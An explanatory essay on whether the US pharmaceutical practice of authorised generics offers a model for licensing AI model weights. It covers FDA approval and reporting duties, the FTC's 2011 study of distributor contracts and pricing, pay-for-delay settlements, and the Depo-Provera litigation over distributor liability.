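# Authorised generics as a precedent for licensing AI model weights

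## Authorised generics and model weights explained

An authorised generic is a brand-name drug that its maker, or another company with the maker's permission, sells without the brand name. It looks like any other generic to a patient, but legally it is still the brand-name product and is sold under the maker's existing approval.

The arrangement may also be useful for AI. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models that other firms want to run on their own machines or sell under their own names. A developer may be willing to allow this, but it will usually want a say in what people do with the model. Governments and customers may want the developer to answer for the model's faults whoever sells it. Drug companies seem to have solved a similar problem by having a second company sell the product while the first stays responsible. How much of this solution carries over to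 AI depends on details of drug law and on how AI models work.

### How a drug reaches the US market

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States tests it on animals and then in clinical trials on people. It submits the results to the federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a New Drug Application. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. The application must include full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's complete composition, a description of the manufacturing methods and controls, and specimens of the proposed label. According to FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*, reviewers then decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, with benefits that outweigh the risks; whether the label is appropriate; and whether the manufacturing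 will preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. FDA's approval therefore covers a particular product, made in a particular way and carrying a particular label. The company that holds the approval is called the approval holder.

A patent is separate from FDA approval and is granted by the Patent and Trademark Office. It gives its owner a right "to exclude others from making, using, or selling an invention", according to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Patent Term Restoration Program*, but does not permit the owner to sell anything. A company that holds a patent still needs approval to market its drug. With approval but no patent, it may sell the drug but cannot use patent law to stop a competitor. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*, a patent may be granted at any time during a drug's development, lasts 20 years from the filing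 date, and can begin or expire regardless of the drug's approval status.

An approval also brings duties that continue after the drug goes on sale. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the approval holder to report any serious, unexpected side effect within 15 calendar days of learning of it, and then to investigate. *Other postmarketing reports*, in the same code, adds a deadline of three working days for reporting contamination or a batch that fails its specification, and requires an annual report on the drug's safety, labelling and distribution. If the approval holder does not keep records of side effects and file the reports, FDA may withdraw the approval, and nobody may then market the product it covered.

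### What makes a generic authorised

The FDA describes an authorised generic as an approved brand-name drug "marketed without the brand name on its label". It is otherwise the same product, though a tablet may have a different colour or marking. The approval holder can sell the branded and unbranded versions side by side, and sometimes charges less for the unbranded one.

Congress defined "authorized generic drug" in 2007, when it added section 505(t) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The term means a listed drug that FDA has approved under subsection (c), the route for full applications, and that is marketed, sold or distributed "directly or indirectly to retail class of trade" with at least one of the following changed: labelling, packaging, product code, labeler code, trade name or trade mark. Repackaging the brand in blister packs or unit doses for use in institutions does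 not count as different packaging.

That definition doesn't mention permission, although "authorised" means that permission has been given. Suppose company A holds the approval for a blood-pressure tablet and company B wants to sell it. If A agrees to supply B, FDA has no new drug to review, because it has already examined the tablet's composition, manufacturing and trial evidence. A only has to list the authorised generic in its annual report to FDA, with the dates it entered and left the market. If A refuses, B has no approval to sell under. A's patents can also keep B out, but B would still need A's consent after they expire, because the approval belongs to A.

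B could instead make an ordinary generic, a copy that a different company develops and manufactures under its own approval. B would file an Abbreviated New Drug Application showing that its tablet has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form, route of administration and conditions of use as the brand, and the same labelling apart from certain permitted differences. The inactive ingredients may differ. B would also have to show that the tablet is bioequivalent, which FDA explains as delivering the same amount of the drug, at the same speed, to the place in the body where it acts. B would not need to repeat the trials, because it could rely on FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. But B would become responsible for its own approval and have to file its own reports, whereas an authorised generic adds a second seller without changing who is responsible for the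 approval.

The 15-day rule also applies to the distributor, the company that sells an authorised generic without holding the approval, if its name is on the label. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the distributor comply by sending every report of a serious side effect to the approval holder within five calendar days, after which the approval holder must deal with FDA. The approval holder can therefore receive information from several sellers. FDA's public listing of authorised generics, last updated in July 2026, is less complete. It draws on the approval holders' annual reports, leaves out later launches by the same or other firms, and often cannot show whether a product is still on sale.

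### Model weights and who gets a copy

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes how an AI model is made. Training software, running on specialised chips, processes a mass of data and produces the model weights, which are billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. The source code fixes the model's structure, but the weights largely determine what it knows and how well it performs. When somebody uses the finished system, the request first passes through operational controls such as safety filters, and the system can keep usage logs. A developer can also train some caution into the weights, but the filters and logs are separate, so a company that receives only the weights does not receive them.

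Most people use the strongest models through hosted access. They reach the model over a network, through a chat window or an interface for other programs, and never receive the weights. Weight transfer means placing a copy of the weights on machines that the developer does not run. The recipient may be a single licensee, a third party that the developer allows to run or resell the model, or it may be the general public, which is usually called open release. Microsoft (2026), in a letter on AI policy, describes open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Open release can still come with conditions. Nobel and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose licence prohibits a list of uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately.

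Probably the most obvious reason for a developer to license a copy of its model weights is that some customers cannot or will not send their data to someone else's servers. The investor Tunguz, in *The Great Segmentation*, describes corporate buyers with strict policies against data retention, mandates to keep data within a jurisdiction, and a growing reluctance to include their intellectual property in prompts. A licensee with its own data centres and sales staff can also reach markets that the developer does not serve. Few firms can do this, because frontier models need scarce and expensive hardware, but a developer that has to monitor its licensees may not mind having only a few.

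Publishing weights also affects the developer's revenue. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a firm that downloads published weights and runs them itself does not buy the developer's hosted service. Alibaba, for example, gives away the weights of its Qwen3-32B model under a permissive licence and charges for running the model on dedicated capacity. A private licence could earn the developer a fee for the copy itself from a customer that would never have accepted hosted access.

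A developer has to weigh this against the loss of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. The list concerns open release. A private licensee differs in that it has signed a contract and the developer knows where to find it, but the developer still has no technical control over the licensee's copy unless it builds controls into the installation. Each installation is also another place where a thief could steal the weights.

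*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite a licence that prohibited it. It favours controlled distribution instead, in which only vetted users get high-risk capabilities. A licensing scheme for weights would work in much the same way.

### The proposal in two forms

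Taken literally, the proposal is for a developer to license an identical product under its original right. The licensee would run the developer's weights unaltered, perhaps under its own name, much as the distributor of an authorised generic sells the brand's tablets in a different box.

Supplying tablets is an imperfect comparison for transferring model weights. A distributor that has sold its tablets must go back to the supplier for more, whereas a licensee with the weights can serve customers for as long as its machines run and can copy the file at almost no cost. Transferring weights is more like handing over the factory. Drug licences may sometimes do that too, so their actual terms matter. Reselling hosted access is more like supplying finished tablets, because the licensee receives only the model's output and the developer can stop the supply.

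It is also unclear what right in model weights would correspond to a drug patent. Anyone who makes a patented drug without permission infringes the patent, even if they never signed a contract. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent on copyright in model weights and says they are unlikely to qualify, since copyright requires a human author. If that is correct, a developer's control over its weights rests mainly on secrecy and contracts, and someone who obtains a leaked copy has not agreed to any contract.

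The structural form of the proposal is more modest and borrows only the pattern of several sellers and one accountable holder. A licensee that learned of a serious failure would have to tell the developer within days, as a drug distributor may report a side effect to the approval holder. The developer would investigate, report to some public body and have the fault corrected everywhere the model runs. This requires no patent or anything like one, but the developer would need to know what the licensees are running, since it could hardly answer for a model that one of them had altered without telling it. The arrangement also needs a sanction. FDA can withdraw a single approval and so end lawful sales by the approval holder and every distributor. An AI version would need an equivalent in statute or in contract.

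Nobody appears to have published a proposal to license model weights on the pattern of an authorised generic, but there is a looser comparison with ordinary generics. *Would You Buy Generic AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) likens DeepSeek V3, a cheap Chinese model, to the ibuprofen that the retailer Costco sells under its own label for 80% less than Advil. In March 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), against $1.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Tunguz claims that the two models matched on most benchmarks, but the evidence is weak because he cites DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, which came out a year before GPT-5.2. His comparison is also about competition, since DeepSeek trained its own weights, needed no permission from OpenAI to sell them, and left OpenAI with no responsibility for what they do. Tunguz ends by asking how a company can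 protect an expensive asset that others can copy in a month, which is a different problem from licensing weights while the developer remains responsible for them.

The drug precedent is awkward for anyone who hopes that a well-known name will keep a developer careful, because an authorised generic is sold without the brand name. A company can be accountable for its brand legally, through duties that a regulator can enforce, and reputationally, because buyers know whose product has let them down. The approval holder of an authorised generic still owes FDA reports on the unbranded tablets and can still lose its approval over them. Whether it must also compensate an injured patient is a separate question, raised by the litigation over the contraceptive Depo-Provera. But buyers see no brand name and may never connect a bad experience with the brand. A developer whose model runs unlabelled inside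 another company's product also loses this visible link to its brand, and it has a legal duty only if a law or contract imposes one.

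## What authorised generic licences hand over: the FTC's study of 119 drugs

*Authorized Generic Drugs* (2011), a study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law in the United States, is probably the most detailed public account of what a brand company gives its distributor. Generic companies had complained that authorised generics took revenue that Congress had meant for them, and in 2005 three senators and a member of the House asked the FTC to study the effect on competition. The study covered 59 brand companies, 59 generic companies and two firms that sold only authorised generics. From October 2007 the FTC ordered companies to supply sales data and internal planning documents, which its staff combined with contracts, commercial price data and FDA records.

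FTC staff identified 119 authorised generics in tablet or capsule form that went on sale between 2001 and 2008. Seven appeared in each of the first two years, then 19 to 21 a year from 2003 to 2006. The approval holders sold 52 of them in-house, often through a subsidiary such as Pfizer's Greenstone. Outside partners sold the other 67, of which 54 came from ordinary commercial contracts and 13 from settlements of patent lawsuits.

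### Marketing rights without the factory

The FTC found that deals with outside companies typically "transferred only marketing rights" and that the brand company kept making the drug. There may have been exceptions, but the usual distributor received finished tablets and did not learn to make them under the brand's approval.

The brand companies wanted a sales channel. They knew how to promote a drug to doctors, but wholesalers and drugstores buy generics mainly on price, from suppliers with a broad range and reliable stock. A brand company could build a subsidiary with the skills to sell to these buyers or hire a company that already had them. An AI developer with no sales staff in a country, or no contacts among its hospitals, has a similar need, but it can keep its weights and have a local reseller sell hosted access.

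Keeping the factory also gives the brand company information and leverage. It knows how many tablets the distributor has ordered, and if it finds a fault in the process, it can correct the next batch itself. A developer that resells hosted access keeps the same advantages, but one that transfers its weights has to rely on the licensee to report usage and install corrections.

The comparison with hosted access fails in one respect. A patient can take a tablet at home without any contact with the factory, but a customer can use a hosted model only by sending its data to the host. Customers who cannot do that want to run the model on their own premises. An ordinary weight transfer would let them but, unlike hosted access, would also let them copy the model, which the developer wants to prevent. A copy that the licensee could run but not read or duplicate would be closer to a tablet than either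 hosted access or an ordinary weight transfer.

### The contract terms and their AI counterparts

The FTC found that a brand company usually appointed one outside seller for each authorised generic. The brand sometimes also gave up the right to sell an unbranded version itself, at least for the first six months. The AI counterpart is a sole licensee for a country or an industry. This would leave the developer dependent on one firm's sales effort, but a single holder of the weights would be easier to monitor than several.

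Many contracts also let the distributor start selling only when an ordinary generic had arrived or was about to, since an earlier launch would needlessly take sales from the full-price brand. Some made a distributor that launched early repay the brand's lost profits, and one from 2005 gave the brand 100% of the net profits for as long as the authorised generic was the only generic on sale. Among 88 products with a protected first generic, counting each strength of a drug separately, 76% of the authorised generics appeared within five days of that generic. Brand companies don't always wait for a competitor. Managed Healthcare Executive's *How authorized generics reduce drug pricing* describes work by Dusetzina and colleagues on companies that launched authorised generics at much lower list prices with years of patent life left, to ward off government action on drug prices.

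An AI developer could similarly forbid a licensee to sell until a rival offered a comparable model, or until the developer had replaced the licensed model with a better one. The first condition would cause arguments, because companies can disagree for months about whether two models are comparable, whereas anyone can see when a generic reaches pharmacies. A date or a score on a named benchmark would be easier to apply.

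The transfer price is what the distributor pays for each batch. Some contracts set it at the brand's direct manufacturing cost, so the brand earned its money later from a share of the profits. Similarly, a reseller of hosted access could pay a price per million tokens close to the developer's running costs. Weights aren't supplied in batches, so the developer would have to charge a lump sum, or a royalty on use that it could calculate only from the licensee's meters.

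Outside settlements, the brand generally took between 50% and 92% of the distributor's profits. One company noted in 2004 that generic partners had once received 20–35% and now got 10% or less. Under settlements, the generic company kept much more, in some cases paying the brand 10% or less. A developer could ask for a comparable share of a licensee's profits, but it probably wouldn't get 90%, because a company that runs a frontier model must buy or rent a lot of expensive hardware, while the drug distributor does not have to build a factory.

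Distributors were free to set their own prices, and many contracts said so expressly. But many contracts also barred distributors from selling the drug at a loss to attract customers for other products. A brand company paid a share of the profits would earn nothing from such sales. A cloud company could create the same problem for an AI developer by including the licensed model free with its storage service and reporting no profit on the model. The developer could prevent this by charging a minimum royalty per token, which would leave the licensee free to set its own retail price.

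Some contracts also barred the distributor from filing for approval of its own equivalent generic, or from selling one. Others allowed it but gave the brand company a similar percentage of the profits from that product too. Some brand companies refused to deal with a firm that had already filed. A developer could forbid its licensee to train a competing model, particularly by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, though it might not be able to enforce the ban. This term matters more for weights than for drugs, because a licensee with the weights has a working model that it can retrain, while a distributor can learn little from the tablets that it could not learn by buying a packet at a pharmacy.

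These terms cover money, timing and competition, and none of them limits who may take the drug or for what purpose. The FTC was studying competition, so it may not have looked for such limits. The brand company also had little need for them, because doctors and pharmacists already control access to prescription drugs. A developer drafting a licence for model weights can therefore borrow much from these contracts about dividing revenue, but will have to look elsewhere for usage controls.

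### Two sellers for 180 days

The complaints that led to the study were about the 180-day exclusivity period created by the Hatch-Waxman Amendments of 1984. Under the Amendments, a company can seek approval for an ordinary generic before the brand's patents expire by certifying that the patents are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. If the brand company sues within 45 days, FDA generally has to withhold approval for up to 30 months. Congress wanted generic companies to take on these lawsuits, so it gave the first company to file a challenge 180 days on the market during which FDA may not approve another generic company's application for the same drug. The generic industry's trade association told the FTC that "the vast majority" of a generic's potential profits come in this period.

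An authorised generic does not need a new approval, so the 180-day rule does not block it. Teva, a large generic company, challenged this over gabapentin, which Pfizer sold as Neurontin. Purepac was the first to challenge the patent, and it shared its 180 days with Teva in return for part of Teva's revenue. Pfizer then launched its own unbranded gabapentin, priced well below Neurontin. Teva asked FDA to ban authorised generics during the exclusivity period, or at least to make Pfizer file a supplementary application first. FDA refused in July 2004, and Teva sued.

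In June 2005, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Teva, which had argued that exclusivity was commercially meaningless if the brand company could ignore it. In *Teva Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd. v. Crawford*, Chief Judge Ginsburg (2005) answered that the specific reward Congress had chosen was a limit on FDA's power to approve later generic applications. The court could not turn that into a limit on how an approval holder markets a drug it may already sell. FDA also could not demand a supplementary application, because it requires those to check that manufacturing changes have not affected a drug's safety or effectiveness. Ginsburg wrote that exclusivity still had value because for 180 days the generic market was "the exclusive preserve of two firms".

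Bills to overturn this result were before both houses of Congress when the FTC published its study. Karst (2011), in *FTC Issues Long-Awaited Final Report on Authorized Generics*, thought the findings might weaken support for them. An authorised generic can still compete with the first generic during the 180 days.

AI has no counterpart to this rule. Selling a rival model does not require approval from a regulator like the FDA, so there is no period when a developer and one challenger have the market to themselves. This affects how the FTC's results apply to AI, because most of them describe what happens when a market with one generic seller gains a second.

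### What the second seller does to prices and revenue

The FTC estimated that an authorised generic lowered retail generic prices by 4–8% and wholesale generic prices by 7–14% during the 180-day exclusivity period. At retail, the average generic cost 86% of the brand's earlier price without an authorised generic and 82% with one. At wholesale, the figures were 80% and 70%.

The first generic company lost far more revenue than those price cuts would suggest, because it also lost customers. When it faced an authorised generic, its revenue was 40–52% lower during the first 180 days and 53–62% lower over the following 30 months. The brand-name product also earned 27–49% less when an authorised generic was on sale. However, the FTC estimated that the brand company's combined revenue from both versions was 6–21% higher, though not all of these estimates were statistically significant. Over a drug's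 first thirteen years on the market, the FTC calculated that this gain was equivalent to 1.9 months of the brand's sales before generics arrived, or about 1.5% of the total.

In documents the FTC collected, the brand companies described the authorised generic as a "price follower" that should aim for around 40% of the generic market and never start a price war. Customers who insisted on the brand name could still buy it at full price. About two-thirds of the 119 products were never on sale during a 180-day exclusivity period, which suggests that keeping some revenue after losing a patent was reason enough to launch an authorised generic.

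*Does NICE influence the adoption and uptake of generics in the UK?* cites two older studies with contrary findings. In a Canadian study of 31 drugs, brand prices were higher where authorised generics had a larger share. In an American study of drugs from the late 1980s and early 1990s, authorised generics limited price competition among generics. These results may be compatible with the FTC's, because an authorised generic that arrives early can discourage ordinary generics from entering, while one that arrives alongside a protected first generic adds a competitor. The FTC also found no consistent effect on price when an authorised generic only replaced an ordinary one in a market without exclusivity.

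Newer data support the FTC's estimates for the 180 days. In a June 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Drake and colleagues studied 146 drugs whose first ordinary generics arrived between mid-2016 and mid-2023. According to Craven (2025), in *Study*, they found that an authorised generic competing with a single ordinary generic reduced prices by 8–10% in Medicaid data and by 13–18% in a survey of what pharmacies pay. The authorised generic took about half of generic sales in the first 180 days and about 30% afterwards.

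### When an authorised generic deters a challenge

If an authorised generic halves the reward for challenging a patent, generic companies might bring fewer challenges, and consumers would lose more in the long run than they gained in those six months. The FTC tested this with a break-even calculation.

The FTC's staff put the typical cost of a patent challenge at $5 million and the cost of developing the generic and applying for approval at $1 million. They measured the rewards against S, the brand's annual sales before generics arrive. Without an authorised generic, the first generic sells at 80% of the brand's old price. The staff put manufacturing cost at 10% of that old price, so seven-eighths of the generic's revenue is profit. Revenue runs at 0.70 × S a year, so profit in the first half-year is about 0.31 × S. The next two and a half years, with lower prices and more competitors, add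 0.58 × S, bringing the total to roughly 0.88 × S. With an authorised generic on the market, the total falls to 0.40 × S.

The staff also assumed that a company that loses its challenge can still sell the drug after the patent expires and just recover its $1 million. If P is the chance of winning, the expected profit in millions of dollars is therefore:

Without an authorised generic: P × (0.88 × S − 1) − 5

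With an authorised generic: P × (0.40 × S − 1) − 5

For a drug with sales of $130 million, about the median in the study, the first formula gives P × 113.4 − 5, which is zero when P is about 4%. The second gives P × 51 − 5, which is zero when P is about 10%. An authorised generic would therefore change the decision only for a challenger that put its chance of winning between about 4% and 10%, and such a challenger would usually have lost anyway.

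Challenges to drugs with smaller sales are easier to deter. At $34 million in sales, the range runs from 17% to 39%, which includes some challenges with a reasonable chance of success. A challenger with an even chance of winning could be deterred if the drug's sales were between $12 million and $27 million. Those drugs made up 13% of the total but only about 1% of spending, and brand companies seldom launched authorised generics for them.

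The number of drugs that faced a first patent challenge roughly doubled between 2003 and 2008, as authorised generics became common. There might have been even more challenges without authorised generics, and one company supplied an analysis suggesting that it had dropped or postponed challenges on two small products because of them. But the FTC's conclusion that they deterred few challenges seems right for the drugs that account for most spending. The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes every case goes to judgment, when many end in a settlement.

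### Paying a rival by staying out

In a settlement, the brand company can offer not to launch an authorised generic during the 180 days. The first generic company can then expect about twice the revenue, and in return it may agree to start selling later. The brand company gives up its unbranded sales but keeps its monopoly for longer. Both companies gain, while buyers pay the full brand price for longer and then a higher generic price. Jon Leibowitz, then the FTC's chairman, called this "a double whammy for consumers" in the FTC's announcement of the study.

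According to the FTC, 39 of the 157 patent settlements with first challengers in fiscal years 2004 to 2010 combined a promise not to launch an authorised generic with a deferred launch by the challenger. Fifteen of the 39 dated from 2010. The drugs involved had annual sales of more than $23 billion. The promise usually lasted about six months, and the challenger's generic could enter an average of 37.9 months after the settlement. The FTC calls this the average delay, but it is the time from settlement to permitted entry. It does not show how much later the generics arrived because of the deals, since some challengers might have lost in court and waited longer.

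The law changed in 2013, when the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* that a patent holder's payment to a company challenging its patent could be unlawful, and that courts had to weigh a settlement's benefits against its harm to competition. Analysis Group, a consultancy, notes that the Court was particularly concerned with payments larger than the legal costs saved or the fair value of any services received in return. But a promise not to launch a product isn't obviously a payment. PYMNTS reports that federal district courts held that it was not one in the cases over Lamictal, in New Jersey, and Loestrin, in Rhode Island. The Rhode Island court reasoned that *Actavis* had dealt with cash.

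Appeals courts reversed both decisions, reasoning that a brand company can transfer value to a generic company without using money, according to Haug Partners' *10 Years after Actavis, the Cases that Follow Tell a Story*. In 2017 a district court in Massachusetts accepted that a promise of this kind, together with a sharply reduced royalty, could count as payment, according to White & Case's *United States* (2023). Brennan's *FTC Calls no-AG Commitment a Pay-For-Delay Agreement* (2019) reports that the FTC reached a similar conclusion in March 2019 about a settlement between Endo and Impax. Proving a case is still hard. White & Case adds that several courts require plaintiffs to supply enough information to estimate what the promise was worth.

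Companies have responded by leaving the promise out. In an interview with Lott (2025) on *A Health Podyssey*, Drake described a typical replacement. The brand company receives 50% of the ordinary generic's profits, but only if it does not launch an authorised generic. It remains free to launch one, but it would be foolish to do so. By 2010, the FTC had already counted eleven settlements with similar terms.

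Drake thinks that such deals are the main reason authorised generics have become rarer. About 90% of top-selling drugs had one in the period that the FTC studied, compared with fewer than 40% in the period that Drake studied. According to Craven, 34 of the 56 drugs whose generics launched in 2016–2018 had an authorised generic, compared with 5 of 40 in 2021–2023. Drake's team identified eight drugs, with combined annual sales of more than $17 billion, whose settlements may have included an agreement not to launch an authorised generic. The number is uncertain because the newer agreements avoid express promises.

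Generic companies defend patent settlements in general. Their trade association puts the savings from them at $423 billion, a figure quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *Patent settlements slash drug costs and expedite access over five years* (2025). The figure comes from the IQVIA Institute's *Assessment of the Impact of Settlements* (2025), a study done for the association that covers drugs whose first generics or biosimilars launched from 2014 to late 2024. Any such saving depends on when the generic would have arrived without a settlement. The savings look large if it would have arrived only after the last patent expired. But Drake argues that top-selling drugs often have ten to thirty patents, most of which would have almost no chance of surviving in court. If so, many generics would have arrived sooner without a deal.

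### Whether AI developers could do the same

When a cheaper rival to its model appeared, a developer could respond by licensing another company to sell the same model unbranded at a similar price, while customers who cared about the name kept paying more. This would be unlikely to halve the rival's revenue. The first generic loses that much because the law has left it with one possible competitor. A new AI model already competes with several others, including some whose weights anyone can download, so one more seller would take a little revenue from each of them.

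A promise not to license model weights would be worth less than a brand's promise not to launch an authorised generic. The brand's promise is valuable to a generic company because nobody else can enter during the 180 days. If OpenAI promised a rival that it would not license its weights, the rival would still face Google, Anthropic and the Chinese open-weight models. The promise would have real value only in a market with very few possible suppliers, such as a government network that only two developers have clearance to serve. In return, the rival might stay out of some other market or withhold the weights of its own model. Such a bargain would settle no patent dispute, so it would lack the usual justification for the drug deals.

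An exclusive licence with a sliding royalty is a more likely route. Suppose a cloud company pays a developer 40% of its revenue from the model while it is the only licensee, and 10% if the developer licenses anyone else. The developer hasn't promised to turn other applicants away, but it has a strong reason to do so, as a brand company does under a tiered royalty. Competition authorities would find this harder to challenge than the drug version. A brand company that withholds an authorised generic can hardly claim to be protecting patients, since the tablets are the same ones it already sells. A developer that refuses to license more copies of its weights can argue, and may well be right, that each extra copy could be stolen or misused.

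## Who answered for harm from an authorised generic: Depo-Provera

The contracts in the FTC's study set how a brand company and its distributor would share money, but a patient who falls ill is not a party to them. Whether anyone must compensate her depends on injury law, which in the United States is mainly state law. Since 2024, thousands of women have sued under that law over Pfizer's contraceptive injection Depo-Provera and its authorised generic.

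The women had developed meningiomas, tumours in the lining of the brain. These are usually not cancerous, but most of the women needed surgery, and many say it left them with problems such as seizures or loss of vision, according to the news report *Pfizer says it couldn't have warned about tumor risk in Depo-Provera lawsuits*. The women claim the drug caused the tumours and its sellers failed to warn of the risk. They also complain that the sellers did not promote a lower-dose version, Depo-SubQ Provera 104, which the women consider safer.

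In February 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who can move similar lawsuits to one court, sent 27 of these cases to Judge M. Casey Rodgers in Pensacola, Florida. The panel's *Transfer Order* created MDL 3140, in which Judge Rodgers decides shared questions once while each woman keeps her own claim. The MDL had 110 cases by mid-March 2025 and 6,289 by late July 2026.

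### One injection, several names

Greenstone sold the unbranded injection from 2004 to 2020, and Prasco took over in November 2020. Lawyers for both sides described the arrangement in a joint filing in May 2025, *Corrected Joint Update and Proposed Agenda* (Seeger, Petrosinelli, Aylstock and colleagues, 2025). Pfizer held the approval throughout, and it made, packaged and labelled both versions.

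In a complaint published by Lanier Law Firm (2025), one woman's lawyers alleged that Greenstone had been a wholly owned Pfizer subsidiary and that Pfizer spun off its Upjohn business in 2020 to create Viatris. The FTC required Pfizer to give up Greenstone's distribution of the injection, and Prasco acquired an exclusive licence to sell it. The women therefore sued Greenstone and Viatris as well as Prasco and Pfizer.

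A patient could not easily have worked out from the packet who made the drug. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a drug's label to give the name and place of business of at least one of the manufacturer, the packer and the distributor. A distributor that names itself must add a phrase such as "Distributed by" or "Manufactured for" to show that it is not the maker, but it does not have to name the maker.

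Most packets also carry a National Drug Code, a three-part number that identifies the labeler, the product and the package. FDA assigns the first part, the labeler code, to a firm that makes, repacks or distributes drugs under its own name. An authorised generic can therefore carry the distributor's labeler code even if, as with Depo-Provera, the brand company put the labels on. The labeler code identifies the firm under whose name the drug was sold, which may not be the firm that made it or the one that holds the approval.

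FDA's public list of authorised generics includes some information that the label omits. It gives the brand name, the approval holder and the date the unbranded version first went on sale, but not the distributor. A woman could learn from it that Depo-Provera had an authorised generic and that Pfizer held the approval. To find out whether her injections came from Greenstone or Prasco, she would need her clinic's or pharmacy's records.

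These records mattered because Judge Rodgers required each plaintiff to produce documents showing that she had used the product of every defendant she named. Prasco had already complained to the panel that many of the women suing it had stopped the injections before it sold any. It asked the panel to bar such women from naming it as a defendant. The panel refused, saying that the trial judge should decide this.

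### How the distributors left the case

From the start, the distributors said they had done little more than sell the drug. PMKM's *Depo-Provera MDL Litigation Updates*, a law firm's timeline, records that Greenstone and Viatris told the other parties in March 2025 that they had no relevant information, partly because they had never made Depo-Provera or held its approval. Pfizer had all the useful information. Prasco similarly said that it had not made the drug and kept no store of scientific or safety information about it.

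In *Case Management Order No. 2* (2025), dated 15 March, Judge Rodgers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida noted "some confusion" about whether the distributors had been involved enough to stay in the litigation. She wanted an early answer, but the distributors did not plan to ask her to dismiss the claims at that stage, so no ruling was expected. She told them to agree with the plaintiffs' lawyers on either sworn statements or a deposition, in which the lawyers could question a witness under oath. All three companies chose to give an "affidavit of non-involvement" within 14 days.

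The name of these affidavits is a little misleading, since the companies described selling and distributing the injection, which Pfizer had made, packaged and labelled under its own approval. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in the joint filing that they had sued the distributors partly to find out their relationship with Pfizer. Licence terms are usually private, and an outsider cannot tell from a label how much say a distributor has.

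By 21 April the plaintiffs were close to releasing Prasco but not Greenstone or Viatris. In that day's *Order* (2025), Judge Rodgers declined to set up early depositions and kept all three distributors in the case until they reached an agreement. She did not explain why Greenstone was harder to release. Perhaps the plaintiffs had more reason to suspect that it took part in Pfizer's decisions, because it had belonged to Pfizer for most of the period in question.

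On 12 June Judge Rodgers signed an agreed order dismissing one distributor from every case, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Distributor Of Authorized Generic Drugs Dismissed From Depo-Provera MDL* (2025). This was presumably Prasco. By mid-July the parties had agreed to dismiss all three companies without prejudice, so plaintiffs could sue them again. But under *Case Management Order No. 4* (2025), the judge would dismiss any distributor named in future, without waiting for a request, unless the plaintiff showed good cause within 14 days.

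The distributors left by agreement, so no court ruled on whether they were liable. The plaintiffs gave up very little by letting them go, because Pfizer could afford to pay and had produced more than ten million pages of documents by late May. If Pfizer had been bankrupt, the women's lawyers would have had a strong reason to keep the distributors in the case and argue that they were liable. Plaintiffs could easily have the same reason in an AI case, where a small developer may license its model to a much richer cloud company.

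In October 2025 Judge Rodgers dismissed a pharmacy from a lawsuit because Illinois law does not require dispensing pharmacies to warn patients, as Mealey's reported in *Depo-Provera MDL Judge Rejects Woman's Remand Motion, Dismisses Pharmacy* (2025). The ruling rested on Illinois law about pharmacists, so it does not settle what duties a distributor has.

### Who may change a warning

Earlier cases help explain why the plaintiffs were willing to release the distributors. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, so a drug company can defeat a state-law claim by showing that federal law forbade it to do what state law required. This defence is called pre-emption. In a case about a missing warning, it depends largely on whether the company had the power to add the warning.

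The company that holds a drug's approval usually answers for harm from the drug. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the musician Diana Levine had lost part of her arm after a clinic injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by a method that let it enter an artery. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth should have given a stronger warning about the method. Wyeth argued that FDA had approved its label, but the Supreme Court ruled for Levine, reasoning that the manufacturer remains responsible for its label at all times. FDA's rules let an approval holder strengthen a warning based on new safety information and use it while FDA reviews the change. Wyeth could have avoided liability only with "clear evidence" that FDA would have rejected the warning.

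The maker of an ordinary generic has no such freedom, because its label must match the brand's. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law therefore pre-empts claims that a generic company should have improved its warning. Law360's *Pharmaceutical Warnings* (2018) explains that the company could not obey a state's demand for a new warning and also keep its label identical to the brand's. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Court extended this to design-defect claims that depended on a generic drug's warnings.

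An authorised generic is hard to place between these two rulings. It is legally the brand-name product, which suggests that *Levine* applies, but its distributor has even less control over the label than an ordinary generic company, which at least holds its own approval. Courts have mostly looked at the company's powers and paid little attention to the product's legal status. In *Stevens v. Community Health Care* (2011), a Massachusetts trial court dismissed all claims against an authorised distributor of a generic drug because the distributor could not change the labelling.

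*Stevens* appears in a list of rulings kept by the defence lawyer who writes as Bexis on the Drug and Device Law Blog. Federal judges in New Jersey in 2012, Georgia in 2016 and New York in 2017 also threw out warning claims against companies that did not hold the drug's approval. The list includes only defence wins, so it doesn't show how often distributors lose. *Stevens* comes from a state trial court, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. Still, several courts reached the same result by the same reasoning, and the lawyers in the Depo-Provera cases would have known this when they negotiated.

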